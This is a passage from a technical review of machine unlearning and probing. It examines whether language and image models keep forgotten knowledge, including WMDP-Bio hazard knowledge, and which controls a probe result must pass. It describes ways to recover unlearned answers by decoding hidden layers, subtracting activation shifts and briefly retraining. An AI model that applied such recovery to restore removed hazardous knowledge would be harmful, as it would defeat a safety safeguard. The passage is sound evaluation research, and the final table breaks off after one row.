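| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | The correct options, rewritten as free answers | Grade from a language model |

SURE and SAM are methods designed to make unlearning harder to undo.

On TOFU, the decoders recovered more from the hidden layers of almost every unlearned model than the model revealed in its own answers. The researchers plot each layer's scores as curves and give exact figures only for the outputs. The output figures had fairly little room to fall, because only 26.7% of the original model's replies implied the true answer before unlearning. The share fell to 18.6% with NPO, 17.4% with RMU and 15.6% with SimNPO.

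On MUSE-News, the decoders recovered a significant amount of article text from several layers. For the questions, they exceeded every model's own score in the last layers. The models' own scores, before and after 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forget set, were:

| | Article text | Text after retraining | Answers | Answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
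| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |

Leakage of article text in the outputs is near zero for NPO, SURE and SAM but not for GradDiff or SimNPO, although Reisizadeh and colleagues describe it as near zero for all methods. None of the methods hid the answers well, since every unlearned model kept at least 60% of the original model's score. A decoder that recovers answers here is therefore partly recovering what the model still outputs.

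The gap between the models' replies and what the decoders recovered from their hidden layers was largest on WMDP-Bio. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO brought the graded scores of the replies close to zero, but the decoders still recovered substantial content.

The free-form decoders recovered far more from the RMU model than its multiple-choice score or earlier linear probes would suggest. On the original multiple-choice questions, the RMU model appeared to have forgotten the most, answering 31.2% correctly, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Linear probes for the correct option had also found almost nothing in RMU models.

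### Is the decoder more powerful than a linear probe?

Reisizadeh and colleagues present this as a limit of linear probes, but their decoder appears to be linear too. That makes it an ordinary multi-class probe, with one class for every token in the vocabulary instead of one for each of four options. They start with the weights of the model's output layer and then adjust them. The two tests therefore differ in what they predict and how they are trained.

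A multiple-choice probe has to predict a letter, which has no biological content and which the model can only work out by comparing the four options with the question. A word from the answer may be readable much earlier, as soon as the model associates it with the subject of the question. Reisizadeh and colleagues similarly note that a model can fail every multiple-choice question simply because unlearning has disrupted the ranking of a few tokens at one position.

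The decoder also gets much more help than the multiple-choice probe. It learns from every token of every training answer, whereas the probe gets one label per question. It starts from weights that already turn activations into words. As it writes, it reads activations that the model computed after processing the start of the reply, so once it has the first part of a name right, the rest is often easy to predict.

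A linear decoder can still have a lot of capacity. For LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-entry activations, the decoder has about 131 million weights. On the MUSE-News questions, it would be trained on only 80 question-answer pairs. It could easily memorise those, so the value of the test depends on how independent the held-out questions are of the training pairs.

The result for RMU is hard to reconcile with the evidence that its noise stops later layers from computing the answers, since no decoder should find answers that never form. The noise may be weaker when a question comes without its four technical options. Or the decoder may have learned from about a thousand training answers what a biology answer usually looks like, and the grader, which gives partial credit, may have rewarded replies that were only close.

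### The missing baseline

Choosing between these explanations would require training the same decoder on a model that never learned the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the original model, which shows how high the score can go when the knowledge is intact but not what it would be without that knowledge. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the news benchmark, instead compares unlearned models with a retrained one, whose score need not be zero.

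On TOFU, a decoder could score well above zero even if the model had never encountered the authors. The benchmark has 20 questions about each author, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the questions, not the authors, into training and test sets. A random split would put about 16 questions on each author in the training set. The decoder could learn an author's name, nationality and genre from those and reuse them in the other four answers. Many answer tokens are also predictable without any knowledge of the author. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on TOFU's retain set, then gave it the correct beginning of each answer about the authors left out. It predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time.

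The main example in Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper has a similar weakness. It is a MUSE-News question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM gave the wrong year, but decoders at layer 28 produced "2005" for all three. The news articles date from after August 2023, too late for LLaMA2-7B's pretraining, but the model could have learned elsewhere that John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005. A model that never saw the article might therefore give the same answer.

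Other measurements in the paper also show why a baseline matters. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question and checked them for leaks, the original model scored 84.3 and the RMU model 96.7. Unlearning can't have added knowledge about TOFU's fictional authors, so some of these hits are probably lucky guesses or replies that the automatic scorer wrongly accepted. Similarly, on MUSE-News, the GradDiff and SimNPO models reproduced more article text after retraining than the original model did before unlearning, so the retraining must have taught them something new as well as recovering what they had kept.

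The held-out sets, each a fifth of the forget set, are also small. TOFU's has 80 questions, and MUSE-News's has only 20 articles and 20 questions, so a single answer can change the MUSE-News average by 5 points.

The results still make retention likely in several of these models, but they don't show how much the models retained. The article text is the most convincing evidence, because nobody can guess the exact wording of an unseen news story, although any two stories share some common words. For TOFU and MUSE-News, the missing control would take little compute, because the original models learned the forget set through fine-tuning and the control only needs the same fine-tuning on the retain set. For WMDP-Bio, the knowledge comes from pretraining, so a true control would require pretraining a new model.

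### Where the change happens

If output-based unlearning mainly affects the end of the network, activations from before and after unlearning should match in the early layers and diverge later. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this by translating TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts, then made it forget two of the 200 authors. Their main method used DPO to train the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. In English, this reduced the model's score on the forgotten questions from 93 to about 3.

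For the same question, the cosine similarity between the model's activations at the question's last token before and after unlearning stayed very high for the first two-thirds of the layers, then fell sharply. This held in all five languages, with a slightly larger early drop in Chinese.

Activations in the early layers can change even when similarity is high. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by 14% of that length, which could be enough to help or mislead a probe. Even unrelated questions produce fairly similar activations in these models. When Xiang and colleagues plotted the activations along the two main directions of variation, the Chinese activations from before and after unlearning formed separate groups as early as layer 10. In most languages, the distance between the average activations before and after unlearning was roughly constant across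 layers, while the differences for individual questions grew towards the output. Unlearning therefore seems to shift all the activations slightly throughout the network and change each question's activation more strongly near the end.

The unlearned model also did not return to its state before it learned about any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the knowledge remains, but even a perfectly unlearned model would not return to that state, because it should still know about the other 198 authors. The right comparison is again a model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

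An intervention gives better evidence of retention. Xiang and colleagues made a second unlearned model, which forgot a different set of authors, and computed its average change in activation at each layer. Subtracting this change from the first model's activations over a few consecutive layers restored more than half of the lost score on the English questions in Qwen2.5-7B, and about 90% in Gemma2-9B. Random vectors of the same size had much less effect. The procedure also recovered answers after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO.

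As with the ablations on RMU models, the intervention was the same for every question and could not have supplied the answers. The researchers chose its strength and location using the forgotten questions themselves, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover. But a few settings cannot encode dozens of facts about invented people, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

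One result doesn't fit the idea that unlearning changes only the late layers. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions about the authors and only 11 on English ones, yet unlearning the facts in English reduced the Turkish score by 55 points. Changes to layers that only produce English could not do that. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the languages share an internal representation of the facts, so unlearning in one language disrupts it for the others. The model may instead have learned to respond to the authors' names with "I don't know". English and Turkish presumably write those names almost identically, which would also help to explain why unlearning in Chinese or Russian reduced the Turkish score by only 16 or 17 points.

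To find out where an answer forms, Kim and colleagues moved activations between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the first on all of TOFU and the second only on the retain set, which left out 5% of the authors. For each token of an answer about an omitted author, they ran both copies on the question and the answer so far. At one layer, they replaced the second copy's activation at the last position, a vector of 4,096 numbers, with the first copy's, and let the second copy finish the computation. This raised the second copy's accuracy on facts it had never learned from 61% to 100%.

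The perfect score is less surprising if the transplant happens near the end, because at the last layer the second copy only has to apply its output layer, which should be almost the same as the first copy's. The informative measurement is the earliest layer from which transplants work at every later layer. Kim and colleagues found that this layer varies widely between tokens. Until that layer, the model is still forming the answer. The remaining layers only have to turn the answer into output, which they can do without having learned the fact.

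This helps to explain why output-based unlearning damages other abilities. Kim and colleagues estimated the point for each input and applied the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO losses there instead of at the output, so that training changed only the layers up to that point. The models' scores on material they were meant to keep rose from between 0.80 and 0.88 to about 0.94, matching the model that had never seen the missing authors. The models also forgot somewhat more thoroughly, although these figures come from a single run. In their usual form, then, these losses do alter the later layers, which the model also needs for its other outputs.

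The transplanted activations came from a model before unlearning, so the experiment shows where answers normally form but not whether they still form after unlearning. Transplanting activations from an unlearned model would test that. If the second copy then gave answers that the unlearned model does not give, those answers must have formed despite the unlearning. The test would not need a decoder trained on the forget set, and its baseline is already known to be 61%.

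## Which controls must a probe result pass to show retention?

Most studies of unlearning in language models lack a retrained baseline. Two recent studies included one for image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They show that a probe can score high mostly for reasons other than retention.

### What a retrained network can still separate

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made it forget one class by several methods, and also trained a network from scratch on the other nine classes. They then froze each network and fitted a linear probe to its last-layer activations, using labelled images from all ten classes. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent:

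| Network | How it unlearns | Own output | Linear probe | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0 | 94.0 | 100% |
| Retrained | Never saw the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0% |
| SalUn | Random labels, changing only the most relevant parameters | 0.0 | 92.6 | 91% |
| Random-label | Random labels for the forgotten images | 0.0 | 92.5 | 91% |
| UNSIR | Damage by noise, then repair on the other classes | 0.5 | 85.3 | 48% |
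| SCRUB | Outputs pushed away from the original network's | 0.0 | 74.8 | −15% |
| NegGrad+ | Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the other classes | 0.0 | 67.1 | −62% |

The retrained network never saw the forgotten class, yet the probe identifies 77.4% of its images. The probe learns the class from its own training images, and the network supplies features that it learned for the other nine. Guessing would give 10%, so transferred features account for about 67 of the 84 points by which the original network's probe beats chance. Only the remaining 17 points can reveal retention. The last column of the table measures how much of that gap each unlearned network keeps:

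retained share = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

For the random-label method, this share is (92.49 − 77.35) / (94.02 − 77.35), or 91%. A negative share means training damaged features that even a network trained without the class would have.

These shares are rough because they depend on the classifier that reads the activations. Gao and colleagues also assigned each image to the class with the nearest average activation. With this simpler rule, the retrained network scores 47.1% and the original still scores 94.0%, a much wider gap. The retained share becomes 71% for random labels and 11% for NegGrad+. The five methods keep the same order, but their shares change a lot.

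The baseline also depends on what else the network has learned. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored 75.0% on one forgotten class in the original network and 85.2% in the retrained one. No unlearned network scored above 79.0%. Because the retrained network scored higher, the unlearned networks' high scores don't show that unlearning leaves the class in the features, although Gao and colleagues present them as a sign that it does. The result is also noisy, with only 100 test images per class. When Gao and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 classes in a third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, the probe scored 30.4% on the retrained network and 66.1% on the original. It scored 57.8% on the random-label network, which is much better evidence of retention than the higher scores on CIFAR-100.

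Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a similar test with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The probe scored 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on the retrained one. The retained share was 72% for POUR-P, a method that projects out part of the last-layer features, and 2% for SCRUB.

The retrained network scores 45% in one study and 77% in the other. Yong and colleagues conclude that retraining leaves the class no longer linearly separable, but an undertrained probe is at least as likely an explanation. They trained the probe for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, which may be enough to find a class that the network already groups together but not one that requires a new combination of features. The networks were also trained differently, so a baseline from one study can't replace a missing baseline in another.

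### How a classifier stops using a feature

The image studies also provide an example that the theory of hidden differences in the readout lacked, in which training produces the gap. In a well-trained classifier, the activations for each class k cluster around their average, μₖ, and the output weights for that class point in the same direction as μₖ. Gao and colleagues found that after unlearning, this alignment stayed nearly intact for the retained classes but broke down for the forgotten one.

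They also derived what gradient ascent should do if the class averages stay fixed and are equally far apart. The output weights for the forgotten class k become

wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ

where γ is between 0 and 1. An image of that class now has a cosine similarity of −1 with its own output weights, the lowest possible value, so every other class scores higher. Here the output layer responds to the feature by steering away from the right answer, and a new probe only needs to turn the weights back.

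To confirm that such a change is enough, Gao and colleagues trained only the output layer, using random labels. Accuracy fell to 0% on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.4% on the others. Because the features had not changed, a probe would read the class just as well as before.

Gao and colleagues then tied each class's output weights to its average activation, so that the output layer alone could no longer suppress the class. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to 31.2%. They count a score below the retrained network's 77.4% as an improvement, but a test of retention should treat 77.4% as the target, because the retrained network never learned the class. They also describe the low scores as consistent across methods, although with random labels the probe's accuracy was still 85.7% and the network's own output was right 80.7% of the time.

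### One baseline score is not enough

Matching the retrained network on a probe doesn't make an unlearned network equivalent to it. Yong and colleagues trained ten networks without the forgotten class, each from a different random seed, to find out how much retrained networks vary. They compared networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each row of X is one network's activation for an image, and the same row of Y is the other network's. The matrix XXᵀ therefore contains the similarity between the first network's activations for every pair of images, and CKA is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of similarities. On images of the forgotten class, CKA between pairs of retrained networks ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. SCRUB had matched the baseline on the probe, but its CKA with these retrained networks averaged 0.52. Another retrained network,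 held out as a check, scored within the range.

A low CKA doesn't prove retention, since any damage would lower it too. UNSIR, for example, scored 0.02 and also lost most of its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep. According to Yong and colleagues, a score outside the range shows that a network differs from retrained ones, but a score inside it doesn't prove that the network has forgotten.

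They also retrained the networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. Seven of the ten networks that had never learned the class reached 90%, taking 44 to 48 passes. Networks unlearned with SSD, a method that dampens selected parameters, needed 25 to 35. Networks unlearned with another method, Amnesiac, never recovered within the time allowed, although a probe could read the class in 74.7% of cases. Those unlearned with SCRUB took only 4 or 5 passes, but their accuracy on every other class had dropped to zero by then, so they had probably learned to give the same answer for every image. Recovery speed is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring accuracy on the other classes.

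Where retraining costs too much, as it usually does for knowledge or opinions from pretraining, researchers have to make do with weaker substitutes.

### What the probe learns on its own

One control is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang fitted linear probes for parts of speech to two layers of ELMo, an earlier language model, and to an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The untrained network had learned nothing from the order of words in sentences, but its probe was 96.3% accurate, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can usually predict its part of speech from that alone.

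Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word a random label to measure how much accuracy a probe could gain by memorizing a label for each word. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, was 20.6 points for the untrained network, 26.0 for ELMo's first layer and 31.4 for its second. The second layer's probe is slightly less accurate on the real task than the first's, but it has less opportunity to memorize words.

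Selectivity can also guide the choice of probe. Shrinking the hidden layer of a non-linear probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was the most common way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

A control task is informative only if the same items appear in both fitting and testing. A probe fitted on some occupations and tested on others cannot predict the random numbers assigned to the new ones, so the split already rules out memorisation. The control is more useful when a probe is fitted on a base model and tested on its chat version with the same occupations. The researcher could give each occupation a random number and repeat the transfer with a second probe fitted to those numbers. If the second probe predicts the random numbers about as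 well as the first predicts the real figures, successful transfer is not evidence of a general direction for the figures.

However, subtracting the control score to get selectivity is an imperfect correction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared ordinary probes with a method that reads out a property through prompts. Selectivity ranked the prompting method last, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that the representation may still contain information needed for the control task, even though the labels are random. The labels depend on word identity, which the model does represent, so part of the control score reflects information in the model. Selectivity works best as a warning. When it is low, researchers cannot tell what the probe has exploited, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues.

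### Recognising the checkpoint instead of the concept

Some probes succeed by recognising which model produced an activation. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to each keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). For each word, two copies learned to give hints without saying it and two learned to refuse requests for it. They also trained one copy in each pair on ordinary conversations, which gave 20 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in total.

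The researchers averaged each model's activations over its reply and fitted a probe to predict the secret word, or to recognise the original model. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The probe was more than 98% accurate at all three layers tested, even when the prompt was a question such as "What is 15 times 27?". It was 100% accurate when the researchers fixed the replies to neutral phrases, so it wasn't relying on clues in the text.

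Bersia and Gaintseva warn against concluding from this result that the model constantly represents its secret word. They split the examples into five parts at random, so replies from all 20 checkpoints appeared in both the fitting and test data. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a way that may be unique to each checkpoint. The probe could therefore learn to match 20 such shifts to their secret words without detecting anything about the words' meanings, such as leaves or moons.

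A better test would split the data by checkpoint, fitting the probe on three of the four models for each word and testing it on the fourth. It would be even easier to repeat the original test with the five words assigned to the 20 checkpoints at random, so that each group contains unrelated models. If a probe still scored 98% on these random groups, the original 98% would not be evidence about the words.

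Bersia and Gaintseva fitted probes on one training condition and tested them on others, and therefore on different checkpoints. They report that the probes transferred broadly. This makes a signature unique to each checkpoint less likely, but models with the same word could still share a signature of their training data, because the refusing models trained on the same hints as the hinting ones, plus further examples. The transfer test also left out the unrelated questions, for which the confound matters most.

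A readout method that was never trained on the fine-tuned models can't have learned their signatures. In one such test, the researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from each fine-tuned model's and passed the difference through the output layer. The secret word ranked near the top of the vocabulary when the model was giving hints. It ranked much lower on unrelated questions and refusals, in some cases about as low as with shuffled labels. The near-perfect probe scores on unrelated questions are therefore weak evidence that the concept itself was present.

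The same problem can arise when each label comes from a different model. If researchers train one model to favour a policy and another to oppose it, a probe can tell the models apart without detecting either opinion.

### From readable to used

A probe result can pass all these controls even if the concept it detects plays no part in what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Shrivastava and Holtzman's pairwise comparisons can't show that a model uses a concept either.

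Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. They fitted a linear probe, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common class. They then ran BERT, an older language model, on the altered activations to predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

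Probes identified the start of a phrase from BERT's last layer with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common class. Removing this information changed word prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the last step of the model did not use it. Probes identified basic parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing that information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions instead reduced it to 89.7%. Across six properties, a very small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

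In this setup, the input showed the word to be predicted. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about phrase boundaries did cause a small drop. Removing information about phrase beginnings also had a larger effect in some middle layers than in the final layer. A finding that information is "unused" therefore applies only to the task and layer tested, and another task might depend on the same information.

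The removal method is itself too blunt. For one property it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared the method with mean projection, which removes one direction per class: the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal, in percent, starting from 94.1:

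| Property removed | Repeated probing | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Basic parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With repeated probing, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three tests, so the large drops are weak evidence about grammar. With mean projection, targeted removal did more damage than random removal every time. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. BERT therefore uses parts of speech, but much less heavily than the first results suggested.

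Both studies included another check that is useful for work on suppressed concepts. They supplied the removed labels as extra inputs and trained the final layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labelled property can explain the earlier drop. With mean projection, accuracy returned to about 97%, slightly above its starting point because of the extra training.

If removing information from a model has no effect, the removal may have missed a second copy. This is one reason *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, avoided ablation. Later layers can also reconstruct information removed from an earlier one. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

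### Steering and its side effects

Steering adds a direction instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αw

where w is the probe's direction and α sets the strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, draws the distinction this way: ablation suggests that a feature is necessary for a behaviour across the inputs tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studied how models represent whether an answer is correct, used two controls for steering. One was a random direction, and the other was the part of that random direction at right angles to w. If either changes the behaviour as much as w does, the result isn't specific to the concept.

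Even a specific effect may come from a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention leaves the range of natural activations. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a distance r of some centre, and two of them are at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to it. Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r). This point is about 1.41r from the centre, so the model would never produce it naturally, even though both coordinates came from natural activations.

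Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless for claims about behaviour if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it switches on a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples of the harmful case. They also reduced the shift in a seven-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty for leaving the natural range, with no loss of accuracy on the behaviour they were testing. They present the penalty as a first step towards a solution.

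Steering may also produce an opinion that the model never held. A model that can write an argument for drug testing must have some internal state that leads to such arguments, and pushing it towards that state may make it favour testing even if it never had that tendency. Before treating a steered opinion as a recovered one, a researcher should apply the same push to a model that never favoured testing and compare how much each model's opinion changes.

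Probes are still useful alongside interventions. Swapping an activation can show that it affects the answer, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out that this doesn't show whether the activation carries the information itself or only passes on an intermediate signal.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe's failure to read information above chance does not prove that the model can't use it, although Elazar and colleagues write that it does. One of their own results fits that claim poorly. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about basic parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read this information accurately only towards the last layers. Probing layer 3 alone would therefore have underestimated how much the model relied on it there.

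The choice of layer can also hide a difference between models. In the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues examined, the original network was nearly as similar to a retrained one as two retrained networks were to each other. Only the last layer clearly separated the original from the retrained networks. The choice of token also matters in a chat model, where harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different positions in the same prompt.

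A probe may also be trained on too few examples. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences from about 40,000 to as few as 400, probes for parts of speech lost little accuracy, but probes for grammatical relations between words got much worse. Success on an easy concept therefore doesn't show that a dataset is large enough for a difficult one.

Finally, the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can read. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a paper on brain imaging, describes this as a drawback of simple decoders, whose advantage is that they reveal the format of whatever they find. Suppose that two entries of an activation are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is "yes" when the entries agree. Neither entry alone helps predict the answer. Logistic regression learns weights of zero and performs at chance,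 although multiplying the two entries gives the answer every time. Real cases are less extreme. For grammatical relations, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe was 89.0% accurate and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, but the larger probe had low selectivity, so part of the gain may come from what it learned itself rather than from information in the activations.

A null result needs a positive control, which means running the same probe, with the same prompts and number of examples, on a model known to have the knowledge. If the probe fails there too, the test was too weak. Researchers can also add an artificial signal to the activations and measure how strong it must be for the probe to detect it. Neither check is enough to show that the knowledge is absent. After RMU, for example, readouts that had worked on the original model failed, but ablation brought the answers back. The table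 lists the controls that each inference needs.

| Inference | What else could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept the concept after training | General features make the concept separable anyway | The same probe on several models trained without the forget set |
| The answer comes from the activations | The probe memorised words, entities or facts | Random labels for the same items, or a test on items left out of the fitting |
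| The probe reads the concept | The probe recognises each fine-tuned model | A test on checkpoints left out of the fitting, and concepts shuffled across checkpoints |
| The model uses the concept | Removal damaged something else | Targeted removal, compared with equally many random directions, then the labels given back |
| The model doesn't use the concept | Other features carry it, or later layers rebuild it | Removal at several layers, with new probes on the later ones, and more than one task |
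| Steering brings back a retained tendency | Any capable model would respond, or the push is unnatural | The same push on a model without the tendency, random directions, and activations kept in their natural range |
| The concept is gone | Wrong layer or token, too little data, or a non-linear code | A positive control, every layer and several tokens, more examples, a small non-linear probe with its own control task, then ablation and retraining |

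## Can training erase the representation as well as the behaviour?

Refusal training, preference tuning and output-based unlearning reward certain answers, so they put little pressure on a model to remove a feature that no longer affects those answers, though slow drift or weight decay can eventually erode it. Suppressed knowledge may therefore persist because of what developers reward rather than because of how networks learn in general. Testing this requires an objective that directly penalises information a probe can read. Neither RMU nor training on synthetic documents does this. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector whatever they encode, and training on synthetic documents is meant to replace a belief, not erase it.

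### When no linear probe can beat a constant guess

A concept is erased for linear probes when none of them can predict its classes better than the best constant guess, which gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that this happens if and only if every class has the same average activation.

The usual losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss at that class's average activation. If all the averages coincide, the probe can do no better than if every activation were the same point, and for a single point a constant guess is optimal. For the converse, take two classes and start a logistic probe at the constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

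−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of class 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages. Unless the averages are equal, a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess.

Many edits would make the averages equal, including replacing every activation with zeros. The method, also called LEACE, uses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

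r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the labels after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT took 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of repeated probing removed 360 dimensions and still left the labels partly readable.

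### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (z + t, t). The concept z is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the two are equally common. The other feature, t, averages zero in both classes. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) recovers z exactly, since w·h = z.

Ablating the direction w turns h into (t + z/2, t + z/2), which does not erase the concept because the averages for "yes" and "no" still differ. Setting the first entry to zero makes the averages equal, but it also removes the t in that entry. LEACE gives (t, t), which removes only z. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 1 + Var(t) for zeroing the entry.

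Suppose that t is always 0 for "no", while for "yes" it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. It averages zero in both classes, so LEACE still gives (t, t), and logistic regression on the result learns weights of zero. But a probe with a small hidden layer can read the concept perfectly, because t² is 0 for every "no" and positive for every "yes". LEACE makes the class averages equal but leaves every other difference between the classes in place.

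Even a linear score can be informative here. If we rank activations by −t, a random "yes" scores higher than a random "no" two times in three, an AUROC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, in general, when two classes have equal averages, a linear score cannot improve a convex loss but can still improve AUROC, which measures ranking. A researcher who erases a concept with LEACE and then reports AUROC may therefore find some signal even though the erasure worked as designed.

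### What linear erasure costs and leaves behind

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to try to erase gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4, but retraining the profession classifier on the erased activations raised it to 15.8. This is possible because LEACE equalises the average activations for women and men overall, but not within each profession.

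Since later layers can rebuild an erased concept, Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations changed by the earlier edits. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing a concept does a lot of damage to a model's predictions when the model relies heavily on it. Erasing a withheld figure that few other predictions depend on should do much less damage, but they did not test any concept that narrow.

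LEACE edits activations while the model runs and leaves the parameters unchanged, so anyone who controls the model can switch it off. Belrose and colleagues suggest building it into training, but they warn that gradient descent might then make the model encode the concept non-linearly. They also conjecture that no practical edit can defeat every non-linear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee against non-linear probes, but only for a new representation that meets two conditions. It must be statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder given both it and the concept must be able to reconstruct the original representation.

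### Penalising what a decoder can recover

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned their decoders into a training objective called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). At each of several chosen layers, a decoder φ predicts every next token of the forget-set text from the activation at that layer. Let Lₚ(θ, φ) be the total loss of these decoders on a model with parameters θ. The inner optimisation finds the best decoders for the current model:

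φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises Lₚ(θ, φ)

The outer optimisation then changes the model to minimise

L(forget) + α·L(retain) − (β/n)·Lₚ(θ, φ*(θ))

where n is the number of chosen layers, and α and β are weights. The forget loss is NPO's and the retain loss is the ordinary training loss. Because of the minus sign, the model gains when even the best decoders predict the text badly.

If the decoders are linear, as they appear to be, LEACE's theorem describes the result this training pushes towards. A fitted decoder with a constant term can always predict each token's overall frequency, so the model can't raise the decoder's loss above the level that prediction gives. The loss reaches that level when the average activation is the same for every next token. PARS therefore pushes towards linear erasure at the chosen layers and does not directly penalise information that a linear decoder can't read.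 It also covers every token of the text, including common words, so it does not single out the facts to be forgotten.

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the penalty to four layers in the second half of each model, which made training two to three times as long as with NPO alone. The table compares the two methods on the measures used for the other unlearned models, before and after the same brief retraining:

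| | Original | NPO | NPO after retraining | PARS | PARS after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, replies that imply the true answer | 26.7 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 13.0 | 20.4 |
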